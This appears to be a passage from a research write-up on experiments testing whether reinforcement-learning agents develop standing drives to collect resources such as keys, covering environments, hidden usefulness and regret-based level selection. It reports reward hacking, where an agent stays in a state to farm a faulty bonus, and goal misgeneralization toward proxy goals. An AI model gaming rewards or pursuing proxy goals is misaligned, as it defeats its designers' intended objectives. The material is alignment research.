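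A mistaken bonus can badly mislead an agent that can collect it repeatedly. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent passes through an intermediate state to reach a goal. To add illustrative numbers, suppose the goal gives a reward of 20, each step in the intermediate state gives −1, and the wait before the next attempt averages 100 steps. The best policy then earns about 0.19 per step. If the reward function mistakenly gives 1 for each step in the intermediate state, continuing to the goal earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. An agent that maximizes this faulty reward stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step.

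Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this simple example, but they describe a similar case in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function that favoured states from which reward was likely to follow, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

A safer way to reward progress is to add a form of reward that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999, as Marklund and colleagues note. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. If holding a key raises the potential, the mouse gets a bonus for picking one up. It loses the bonus when it uses the key, or when the episode ends if the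 final state has a potential of zero, so a useless key brings no lasting gain. However, this guarantee covers only which policies are best, and frequent bonuses for keys could still reinforce a habit of collecting them during training. For an experiment on standing drives, rewarding only the cheese is simpler.

### Environments that already vary what objects do

Several existing environments change the effects of objects between episodes. Most are used for research on *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. None was built to test for standing drives, but some have parts that an experimenter could reuse.

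*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a 3D game in which the player uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones. The player scores only by dropping stones into a cauldron, which earns −3, −1, 1 or 15 points per stone. An episode has ten one-minute trials, each with three stones and twelve potions. At the start of each episode, the game draws one of 167,424 "chemistries", which determine what the stones are worth and how the potions change them. A potion that improves a stone in one episode may make the same stone worse in the next. In some chemistries, no single potion can make certain changes.

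Potions in Alchemy fit the definition of a resource, since they earn no points and their usefulness varies, but the player hardly acquires them. In a simplified, symbolic version of the game, each action puts a stone into a potion or the cauldron, so there is no separate pick-up to count. Alchemy's two reference players are more reusable. An "oracle" receives the full chemistry and searches for the best actions, while an "ideal observer" has to infer the chemistry from what it sees. An experimenter could use players like these to calculate how useful a resource is to agents that know what it does and to agents that have to find out. Later papers have also used Alchemy to study exploration. One of them, *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024), presents the game as text.

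The original version of XLand, a 3D world from DeepMind, varied the landscape, goal and opponents between tasks, but objects always followed the same physics (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). Because the goal changed, a purple sphere could matter in one task and be irrelevant in the next. Each player also had a gadget, such as one that froze an object for five seconds. That gadget helped if the player needed to stop a rolling sphere and might be useless otherwise, but players received it at the start and couldn't choose whether to acquire it.

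DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team introduced XLand 2.0 in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). In this version of XLand, each task has its own "production rules", so the effects of objects can change between tasks. For example, one rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come near each other. The designers can show a rule to the agent or hide all or part of it. They also filter tasks by comparing the agent's score with that of a policy that does nothing. Someone testing for standing drives could adapt this filter to estimate how much a resource helps in worlds too complex to solve exactly, by comparing a capable agent's scores with and without the resource. The estimate would be too low if the agent didn't know how to use the resource.

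*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is a much faster two-dimensional version. It is the closest of these environments to the proposed design, because it deliberately includes useless objects. *Distractor objects* appear in no rule, so they do nothing. *Distractor rules* use up objects that the task needs and produce nothing useful, which can make the task impossible to finish. The agent can carry only one object at a time, so it can't carry a useful object while holding a distractor. By default, the agent doesn't see the rules, but an experimenter can reveal them.

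To use XLand-MiniGrid as a test, the experimenter would count how often an agent picks up distractors after it has had a chance to learn that they do nothing. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a program can compute the exact sequence of subgoals for every task, because the simulator contains the goal and the rules. That sequence would identify the objects the agent needs, but not how much return it loses by fetching others. The experimenter would also have to remove tasks whose goal is to hold an object, since picking it up is then part of the task. *CODE-SHARP* (2026), which uses XLand-MiniGrid, evaluates agents on 20 targets, 18 of which consist of picking up a particular object.

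*MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) presents a kit for building levels based on the dungeon game NetHack. The kit has 450 items, and its language for describing levels can place things at random or include them with a chosen probability. The experimenter separately sets which events earn rewards. In one example, the agent has to eat an apple at the centre of a labyrinth guarded by a Minotaur, and can pick up a wand that kills the monster. The wand is a resource because the only goal is to eat the apple. If the experimenter included the Minotaur in half of the levels, the agent would need the wand in some and could ignore it in others.

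NetHack's richness also creates problems. Its keys have no colours, so a designer can't use colour to show which key fits which door. Many items have several uses, which makes it hard to guarantee that an item is useless. A towel, for instance, can serve as a blindfold or, when wet, as a weapon. Samvelyan and colleagues let designers restrict the agent's actions, and removing an item's other uses this way would make its label more reliable.

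## Decide whether the agent can tell that the resource is useful

The agent never sees the label that the generator gives each level, so the behaviour that earns the most reward depends on what the agent can see or find out for itself. If nothing in a maze shows whether a key works until the mouse has fetched it, even a perfect agent will fetch some useless keys, and training will reward it for doing so.

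A maze with one key and one locked closet could have three versions. In the first, the mouse can see from the start whether the key is useful, because a useful key has the same shape as the lock. In the second, all keys and locks look alike, but a sample key hangs on a chain beside a sample lock near the starting square. The mouse can spend a few steps trying the sample key, and the result holds for the whole level. In the third, the mouse can learn whether the key works only by carrying it to the closet.

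### What each version rewards

Suppose the key is useful in half of the levels and adds 1 to the return when it is, while fetching it always lowers the return by 0.1. An agent that always fetches the key gains 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average, compared with 0 for one that never does. If the agent can see whether the key is useful, it can fetch it only when it is, which raises the average gain to 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45. If it has to try the sample key first, which lowers the return by 0.02 per level, the average gain is 0.43.

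| Version | Best policy | Average gain | Useless keys fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from the start | Fetch the key only if it fits | 0.45 | None |
| Cheap trial | Try the sample, then fetch the key only if the sample works | 0.43 | None |
| Unknown until fetched | Always fetch the key | 0.40 | All |

In the third version, randomizing usefulness therefore rewards indiscriminate collecting, the habit it was meant to prevent. An agent trained this way could fetch every useless key in the final test and still be doing exactly what it was rewarded for in training.

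The general conditions are short. Let $p$ be the probability that the resource is useful, $b$ the benefit when it is, $c$ the cost of acquiring it and $k$ the cost of a trial. Without any information, acquiring the resource beats leaving it alone when

$$pb > c.$$

Trying first gives $p(b-c) - k$, while acquiring blindly gives $pb - c$. Subtracting the second from the first shows that trying first is better when

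$$(1-p)c > k.$$

The left-hand side is the average loss from acquiring useless units, which is all that the trial saves. In the example it is 0.05, so a trial with $k = 0.06$ would not be worth making. Trying first must also be better than ignoring the resource, which requires $p(b-c) > k$. The largest $k$ an agent should accept is therefore the smaller of $(1-p)c$ and $p(b-c)$.

If $pb$ is less than $c$ and the agent cannot tell whether the resource is useful, the best policy is never to acquire it. An agent with this policy would pass a test for over-collection but would also leave useful keys behind. When there is a single key of unknown usefulness, reward can only train the agent to always collect it or never collect it, and neither is need-sensitive acquisition.

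Raising the pick-up penalty to 0.4 widens the gap between the policies from 0.03 to 0.18. Always fetching the key now gives 0.10, while trying first gives 0.28. Training therefore favours checking much more strongly.

An unreliable signal can be no more useful to the agent than no signal. Suppose a key's colour correctly shows whether the key is useful 85% of the time. A key whose colour suggests it is useless still has a 15% chance of adding 1 to the return. The expected gain of 0.15 is larger than the 0.1 penalty for fetching the key, so the agent should fetch it whatever its colour. Skipping a key would be worthwhile only if the colour were right more than 90% of the time.

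An agent can more easily tell whether keys are useful in levels with several of them, because it can test the first one. Suppose a maze has five keys and five closets, and either all of the keys work or none do. Fetching all five gives 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 on average. Fetching one, trying it in a lock and continuing only if it works gives 0.4 + 4 × 0.45 = 2.2. An agent that follows this better strategy still takes one key when none of them work, so the experimenter should count only the keys that the agent takes after it has had the chance to learn that they don't work.

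One way to choose training levels is to pick those where the agent's return is furthest below the best possible return. Hiding the resource's usefulness complicates this, because an agent that doesn't know it can't be expected to do as well as one that does.

### Memory, and training that rewards finding out

An agent that learns at step 10 that the keys don't work has to use that information at step 50. The feedforward networks that Langosco and colleagues trained cannot do this unless the evidence is still on the screen. A recurrent network can do it without the evidence on the screen because it passes a hidden state, which is a set of numbers, from each step to the next.

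Memory is useful only if training teaches the agent what to store and how to use it. Meta-reinforcement learning can teach this by training the agent on many related tasks. *RL²* (2016) describes an early method with two learning processes. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights of a recurrent network, while the network's activations quickly adapt the agent to the current environment with the weights fixed. The agent plays several episodes in the same environment, and training maximizes the total reward over all of them. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this gives the agent an implicit reason to explore quickly, since what it learns early raises its later rewards.

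In the experiment with keys, the mouse could play the same maze three times without losing its hidden state. If it found in the first episode that the keys didn't work, it could ignore them in the next two.

In VariBAD, a later method, one part of the network maintains an estimate of which task the agent is facing, and the policy acts on that estimate. The ideal is a Bayes-optimal agent, which weighs each possible task by its probability and explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. *VariBAD* (2019) reports performance close to that ideal in a small gridworld with a hidden goal. By the third run, the agent did as well as one that was given the goal's location.

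None of this requires an exploration bonus. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents only on a greedy objective in gambling problems and gridworlds, and the agents still sought information. They stopped when the researchers removed either the agents' memory or the recurring structure that made past experience informative. A level generator has to supply that structure. If each key in a maze works or fails independently of the others, the agent learns nothing about the others by trying one.

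The kind of memory an agent has also matters. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* tested DeepMind's agent AdA on 1,000 new tasks in XLand 2.0, and AdA's scores improved with more attempts on over 80% of them. In one hand-made task, combining the wrong pair of objects destroys them, but the task resets before the next attempt. With one or two attempts, AdA tried different combinations and either found the solution or reached a dead end. When it had eight, it did nearly as well on the last attempt as an agent trained further on the test tasks. A plain recurrent network could not adapt in XLand 2.0. Adding attention, which lets a network look up stored activations from earlier steps, recovered most of the performance of AdA's Transformer. *METTA* (2026) also credits long memory for its agent's ability to reuse evidence from earlier episodes. An agent that only has to remember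 one fact in a maze should need far less memory.

### How training can teach an agent not to try

Even an agent with memory may never learn to test whether the resource is useful. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) describe a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. Exploring helps only if the agent can already use what it finds, but the agent can't learn to use information it never gathers.

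The advantage of trying the sample key first can be small. Trying it gives at most 0.43, compared with 0.40 for always fetching the key. An agent that tries the sample but then passes up a working key just once in 15 times loses the whole advantage of 0.03. Early in training, the agent will surely make more mistakes than that, so trying the sample will lower its return. The agent may then learn to stop trying the sample, and fetch every key instead, before it has learned to use the result.

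*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) demonstrates this kind of failure in a gambling game where the agent made 100 choices among several levers. The first lever always gave a reward of 0.5. The others averaged zero across games, though some gave more than 0.5. The best strategy was to try the other levers and then stay with a good one. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first lever. Its average score over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 127.7 for the paper's own method. When Norman and Clune reduced the guaranteed reward to zero, so that exploring no longer meant giving up reward, RL² did well.

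Their maze experiment is more directly relevant to keys. Each maze contained three objects that looked alike, and each had a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gave −1. An agent could gain reward by finding a good object and returning to it in later episodes. RL² and VariBAD instead learned never to move and scored zero in all five training runs.

If the keys in the five-key maze worked in only 5% of levels, fetching one would lose 0.05 on average, but fetching one and continuing only if it worked would gain 0.13 overall. An agent might never learn this second strategy. It would then leave all the keys alone and appear to have no drive to collect them. The experimenter therefore has to check that the agent still collects keys when they work.

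One way to avoid the trap is to train one policy to explore and another to exploit, then combine them after training, as Norman and Clune do. However, their exploring policy ignores the reward it loses, so it might gather keys even when doing so loses a lot of reward. Experimenters using this method should therefore count surplus keys only after the exploiting policy has taken over.

Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, gives the agent an identifying code for each training problem. One policy learns to solve the problem using the code, while another learns to gather the same relevant information by exploring, because no code is available in the test. Using DREAM for the keys would mean relaxing the rule against showing the agent anything that reveals the label. A simpler option is to choose numbers that make the first pick-up worthwhile on average. With five keys that work in half of the levels,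 the agent gains an average of 0.4 from picking up the first one, and also learns whether to take the rest.

### How well agents have inferred hidden rules in Alchemy

Alchemy, the potion game, provides detailed evidence on whether agents can discover what objects do. The rules stay the same for all ten rounds of an episode, so a player can experiment in the first round and use what it learns in the other nine.

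Wang and colleagues compared trained agents with three programmed players. The oracle, which knew the rules, averaged 288.5 points per episode. The ideal observer, which had to infer them, averaged 284.4, about 1.4% less. The third player dipped stones into potions at random until a stone reached the highest value, and averaged 145.7.

The trained agents did about as well as the random player. In the 3D game, an agent trained with the algorithm IMPALA scored 140.2 and one trained with V-MPO scored 156.2. Even after a billion training episodes, V-MPO scored only 155.4 in the symbolic version, where it didn't have to interpret images or move around. The agent's experiments provided enough information to identify the rules, but it didn't use that information. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the last round than in the first, but the V-MPO agent didn't.

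Wang and colleagues then gave the agent a description of the current rules. In the symbolic game, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's. The same kind of agent had failed when it had to infer the rules, so this is good evidence that visible usefulness makes a task easier to learn. In the 3D game, the description helped less until they also supplied the symbolic observations. They concluded that the agent had trouble connecting the description to what it saw. A signal about keys could fail in the same way if it appeared in a corner of the image, far from the keys.

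The agent could also learn without a description. When Wang and colleagues trained it both to do its usual task and to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present, its score in the symbolic game approached the ideal observer's. The prediction task added no reward for using potions, so it suits an experiment on collecting better than a bonus for trying things would.

Later agents came closer to the ideal observer's score by planning. In *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) trained a Transformer on a million episodes of random play to predict the results of actions. Their agent used these predictions to search possible action sequences before each move. It scored 251.5 in the symbolic game, closing about three quarters of the gap between the random player and the ideal observer. With a search one hundredth as large, it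 scored 79.3.

*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on a text version of the game without training them on it. A revision covers models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini beat the random player unaided, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not do so reliably. No model improved significantly between the first round and the last five, although Gemini had less room to improve because it started well. When asked to summarize their observations after each round, all the models except o4-mini improved. The researchers ran only ten episodes per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

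The rules also changed halfway through, without warning. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered their earlier performance when they had summaries and some general information about the game, but their scores collapsed without this help. Similarly, an agent that has learned that keys work may keep collecting them after they stop working because it hasn't revised that belief. This would look like a standing drive unless the experimenter gave the agent clear evidence of the change.

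Nobody appears to have published Alchemy game scores for a model released in 2026. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) uses the game to study rewards for informative experiments, and evaluates them by how well a model can then predict potions' effects. One reward worked well when outcomes were reliable but did worse than random choice when they were noisy.

Hidden usefulness is still worth trying in a maze, because a mouse with a sample key has to distinguish only two cases, whereas Alchemy has many thousands of possible sets of rules. But these results show that an agent can gather the relevant evidence and still not act on it, so the experimenter should record separately how often the mouse tries the sample and how often it then fetches a key it has just found to be useless.

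### When the agent sees only part of the maze

The agent may also be unable to tell how useful keys are because the chests are out of sight. A reader of Barnett's proposal suggested that his experiment was more likely to produce a key collector if the agent saw only the 5-by-5 grid of squares around it and had a recurrent network to remember where it had been. Such an agent has to wander, and it does well in training by picking up any key it sees. The reader expected it to keep doing this in the test and to open a chest only when it came across one.

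The prediction is plausible, but the behaviour might be sensible rather than a sign of a standing drive. Suppose picking up a nearby key now would lower the return by 0.02, while coming back for it later would lower it by 0.2. The agent should take the key if the chance of needing it is above 10%. A mouse that has explored only a quarter of the maze can seldom tell that the chance is lower than that.

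The baseline's surplus count would be misleading here, because a mouse with a limited view doesn't know how many chests remain. The experimenter could show the number of unopened chests as a separate input, or count only the keys that the mouse takes after it has seen the whole maze. In the second case, the mouse also needs enough memory to recall what it saw.

Agents can over-collect even when they see the entire grid, as Shah and colleagues' 25-step agents did with shields. No published experiment appears to compare full and limited views in Barnett's maze. The full view is the better choice for a first experiment, because a useless pick-up is then much harder to explain as a precaution.

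### A clear signal can become the thing the agent obeys

A clear signal makes it easier for the agent to learn to collect a resource only when it needs it, but may also give the agent a shortcut. Suppose a green lamp is lit whenever the keys in a level are useful. "Collect keys when the lamp is lit" then earns the maximum reward in every training level, and the agent never has to look at the locks. If the lamp is lit in a maze where the agent already has enough keys, it may still collect more, because training would have made its drive to collect keys depend on the lamp without removing it.

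Wang and colleagues' results may show this drawback. The agent that received the full rules was less effective at narrowing down the possible rules through its own experiments than the one that received only a running list of those still possible, because it already had the answer. They did not report what happened when the description was wrong or missing, and an experimenter would need to know this about the lamp.

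It is safer to make usefulness visible through the facts that cause it. In the maze, the shape of a lock, the number of closets and the keys the agent already holds determine whether another key would help. The agent can still learn a shortcut, such as "ignore round keys", but varying these facts between levels makes each shortcut fail somewhere in training. If a lamp always correctly signals whether a key would help, relying on it never fails in training, so only a test in which the lamp is wrong can show whether the agent relies on it.

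For the main experiment, most levels could show these facts openly, and a smaller share could hide whether the keys fit and provide a sample to try. The levels with samples would give the agent practice at finding out whether the keys fit, so that it does not depend entirely on what it can see at the start. However, the agent might learn to try every sample, even when it can already see whether the keys fit. To detect this habit, experimenters could put a sample in some of the levels where the shapes are visible and count how often the agent stops to try it.

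## Set how often the resource is useless, and how levels are chosen

In the worked example, half of the training levels contain useless keys. If such levels were rare, collecting every key would lower the average reward so little that training might not remove the habit. The experimenter can generate more of these levels, or have a program find the levels where the agent does badly and train on those more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these two approaches in theory and in three kinds of maze, including the one with keys and chests.

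### Distinguishing levels

A *distinguishing level* is one in which some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does measurably worse on the true goal. A constant $C$ fixes what "measurably" means. Level θ is distinguishing if there is a policy π such that

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi';\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C.$$

With $C = 0.05$, a maze is distinguishing if a perfect key collector could end up more than 0.05 below the best possible return. A maze whose only useless key lies on the shortest path to the cheese is not distinguishing, because picking up that key doesn't lower the return. So the share of mazes with useless keys can be larger than the share in which collecting them lowers the return.

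Abdel Sadek and colleagues use α for the share of distinguishing levels in training and β for their share in the test. The risk is greatest when α is close to zero, and the harm when β is close to one. In the original 2022 keys-and-chests experiment, α was about zero because every training maze had twice as many chests as keys.

### Why a rare loss may not remove the drive

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return on the training levels is within ε of the best, where ε is called the optimization tolerance. Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues applies when returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, then some policy counts as nearly optimal in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in the test and falls more than βC short of the best test return.

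The proof starts with non-distinguishing levels, where a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so it loses nothing. In distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists among those that training might accept. Whether training produces that policy depends on the network's inductive bias, which the theorem does not account for. No one knows the value of ε for a real training run either, so an experimenter can't use the theorem to calculate a safe share of useless levels.

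The proof also allows for the worst case, in which the proxy policy loses everything in a distinguishing level. A useless key usually costs far less. Suppose the mouse is 10 steps from a piece of cheese, and fetching a useless key makes the trip 14 steps long. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is

$$0.99^{9} - 0.99^{13} \approx 0.9135 - 0.8775 = 0.036.$$

If 10% of training levels contain such a detour, and the rest cost a key collector nothing, its average loss is 0.0036.

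| Discount factor | Return without detour | Return with detour | Loss in that level | Average loss at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9135 | 0.8775 | 0.036 | 0.0036 |
| 0.999 | 0.9910 | 0.9871 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |

The same reasoning as in the proof gives a more general condition. If the proxy policy loses at most $L$ in each distinguishing level, it counts as nearly optimal whenever

$$\alpha L \leq \varepsilon.$$

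If ε is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, a key collector that makes the four-step detour remains acceptable until α exceeds 28%. With a discount factor of 0.999, it remains acceptable even if every training level contains the detour, because the loss of 0.004 is below ε. Making useless keys more common can't compensate for a very small loss from collecting them, so the level generator needs to enforce a minimum loss. If that minimum is 0.1 and half of the levels have useless keys, indiscriminate collecting would lower the average return by at least 0.05, about 14 times as much as in the 0.99 example.

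### What share was enough in experiments

The simplest way to set α is *domain randomization*, training on levels drawn from a fixed random distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built one generator for mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests and another for mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. The 10-key mazes are mostly distinguishing. For each training maze, the program used the 10-key generator with probability α and the 3-key generator otherwise.

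They trained agents with α between 0.00001 and 0.1, and also at 0 and 1. Each agent trained for 400 million steps with a discount factor of 0.999. They measured each agent's average return on a batch of 256 mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests.

Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized until α reached about 10%. Below that, they earned low returns in the test mazes, although they did well in mazes with three keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded the average number of keys each agent was carrying, which rose and fell with the failures. This average is a less direct measure than a count of surplus pick-ups, because it also rises when an agent gathers three useful keys before opening any chests. An agent has taken too many keys if it carries more than three in a maze with three chests.

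The failures at low α are less surprising given how few training mazes would have had surplus keys. Each training batch came from 256 parallel mazes, with 128 steps in each. If every batch contained new mazes, 400 million steps would cover about 3.1 million mazes. Around 310,000 of them would have surplus keys with α at 0.1, but only about 31 would with α at 0.00001.

Agents trained only on mazes with surplus keys (α = 1) did worse when keys were scarce and chests plentiful, a situation they had never met in training. An agent that has to learn when keys are useful needs many training levels of both kinds.

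### Why no single percentage transfers

Other environments needed different shares. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Langosco and colleagues had earlier varied how often the coin in CoinRun appeared at a random position instead of at the right-hand end.

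| Environment | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which domain randomization worked |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and Chests (2025) | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| CoinRun (2022) | Move right | 2% greatly reduced the problem |

The 2% figure for CoinRun was the smallest positive share that Langosco and colleagues tried, so it is not a threshold, and larger shares helped further. They measured how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end of the level, whereas the 2025 experiments measured return.

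The reward lost by following the proxy policy can't explain all of these differences. In Cheese on a Dish, going to an empty dish ends the episode with no reward. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that waits in an empty corner also gets no reward, yet agents needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels to learn to look for the cheese.

The agent's observations also matter. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed the dish in one input grid instead of six, domain randomization became fairly robust even at low values of α. A maze with bright keys and hard-to-see closets might therefore need more useless keys in training than a maze where both are equally easy to see.

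Longer training lowers the required share somewhat. With α at 0.1%, agents in Cheese on a Dish gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less, even after 1.5 billion steps.

The kind of distinguishing level matters as well as the number. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top-right corner. Once that region covered more than a few squares, the cheese was not in the exact corner in most training mazes. The agent still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, presumably because heading there brought it close to the cheese. By the same logic, an agent might learn less from many mazes with one spare key nearby than from a few with seven spare keys scattered about.

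An agent's earlier training may also affect how many useless levels it needs. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained copies of those agents to reach a different object. When later offered pairs of objects, the retrained agents still favoured features of their first goal. Similarly, an agent first trained on levels where keys always help might keep collecting keys after the experimenter introduces useless ones.

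This comparison is limited because, in the experiments that showed the persistence, nothing in the second stage penalized the agent for pursuing its old goal, whereas fetching a useless key lowers the return. Brown and Young also used only one random seed per agent, and their model of the agents' preferences predicted almost as well when it ignored the order of training. Mixing useful and useless keys from the start is still simpler for a first experiment.

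The experimenter therefore has to find how often the resource must be useless in each environment. One way is to train separate groups of agents with keys useless in 0%, 1%, 10% and 50% of levels, then plot surplus key pick-ups against that percentage. The 0% group serves as the baseline.

### Choosing levels by regret

An experimenter who can generate useless keys at will can simply make them common. Choosing levels becomes more important when distinguishing levels are rare and nobody knows in advance which ones they are. The usual measure for this is *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets:

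$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

If the best return in a maze is 2.9 and an agent that collects keys gets 2.1, the agent's regret is 0.8. The program that selects levels can pick out this maze by its high regret, without any information about the keys.

Selecting levels by regret is a form of unsupervised environment design, in which a "teacher" program chooses levels for the agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) treats domain randomization as the simplest form, with a teacher that gives every level the same score.

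*Prioritized level replay* (PLR) selects from levels that a random generator has already produced. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version that works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of new mazes, let the agent play them without learning from them, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the mazes with the highest regret in a store, which in these experiments held 4,096 levels.
3. In about one cycle out of three, draw mazes from the store instead, favouring those with high regret. Train the agent on them and update the estimates.

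As the agent improves in a stored maze, its regret there falls, and mazes that it handles worse take its place.

PLR can replay a rare maze many times but can't make more like it. The program generates two batches of mazes for each batch it trains on, so the agents in Keys and Chests would have played about 6 million new mazes. With α at 0.00001, only about 60 of those would have had surplus keys. If the regret estimates missed one of these mazes when it first appeared, PLR would lose it.

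*ACCEL*, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a step that copies and changes promising levels. After each round of training, it makes 12 small random edits to the mazes the agent has just played, estimates the agent's regret in the edited mazes, and keeps those where regret is high. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall, or move the mouse, a key or a chest. Edits never changed the number of keys or chests, so editing a maze with surplus keys could produce many more mazes with surplus keys, but editing a maze with scarce keys could not produce any.

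Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret would not work. Some mazes have walls around the cheese, so every agent gets zero return there and learns nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this rule in Cheese in the Corner, and for most training distributions unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the store. The agents did not become competent even in ordinary mazes. Regret is zero in an unsolvable maze because the best achievable return is also zero, and for this reason *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes regret as giving unsolvable levels low priority.

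### What minimizing the worst regret guarantees

The ideal form of this training looks for a policy whose regret is as small as possible in the distribution of levels where it is largest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where Λ is any distribution over the available levels. Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that a policy within ε of this minimum will also be within ε of the best return in the test, whatever the value of α.

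This follows because an agent that can see the whole level could, in principle, play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels, including the one in the test. If pursuing the proxy goal raised its regret above ε on any level, its worst-case regret would also exceed ε.

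The guarantee applies to return, not to key collecting itself. With a discount factor of 0.999, the four-step detour lowers return by only 0.004, so a policy that always takes it could satisfy Theorem 2 with an ε of 0.01. An agent can therefore have a persistent drive to collect keys that require only a short detour and still be almost optimal by this measure.

The guarantee also applies only to levels the teacher could have chosen. The proposed design keeps mazes with free routes out of training, so Theorem 2 doesn't imply that an agent will ignore keys in those mazes, even if training works perfectly on all the others.

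Real training programs don't solve this minimization problem exactly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* notes that the guarantee holds if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the teacher could do better by changing its strategy alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ if the teacher only finds levels within δ of the highest possible regret. But if the teacher rarely encounters mazes with surplus keys, the levels it finds may fall far short of the highest regret.

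### When the program has to estimate the best return

Calculating regret requires the best achievable return in each maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both solving each maze exactly and using the highest return the agent had ever achieved in it. With the second method, they estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average return from that highest return.

ACCEL with exact solutions was robust at every positive α tested in all three environments. Even with α at 0.001%, it multiplied the few distinguishing levels it found. Estimated regret also worked fairly well in the two simpler environments. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, every regret-based method generalized correctly with α at 1%, while domain randomization needed about 10%.

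In Keys and Chests, however, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. It didn't select mazes with surplus keys any more often than the random generator produced them. The reason is that an agent seldom gets a high return by chance in a maze with only three chests, so its record there understates what is possible. Some invented numbers show how this can reverse the ranking:

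| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's highest so far | Agent's current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The agent has much more to learn in the maze with surplus keys, but the program prioritizes the other maze. ACCEL then fills its store with edited copies of that maze, which may be why it did worse than PLR when both used the same estimates.

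Estimated regret works poorly when the agent has a firm habit. If a key-collecting agent makes the same long detour every time it plays a maze, its highest return equals its average, so the estimate is zero. The estimate can reflect the return lost to the detour only if the agent sometimes skips it.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found a related problem in a maze with one key and one locked door. The agent needed the key in only a small minority of the randomly generated levels, where the door blocked the way to the goal. PLR with either of two common regret estimates performed extremely poorly on test levels that required the key. One of these estimates, MaxMC, relies on the highest return so far, much like the estimate that failed in Keys and Chests.

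Mead and colleagues proposed an alternative called Maximised Negative Advantage. It uses the critic's predictions to find moments when the agent could apparently have expected a higher return than it went on to get. For example, if the critic predicts 0.9 when the mouse stands near the door with a key, and the mouse then wanders off and ends up with 0.5, the drop counts towards its regret. The score is zero if the agent has never solved the level, so that the store doesn't fill with impossible mazes when the critic's predictions are too high. PLR did much better with this estimate. Another method, which builds each maze as the agent explores it, did better still but took about four times as long to train.

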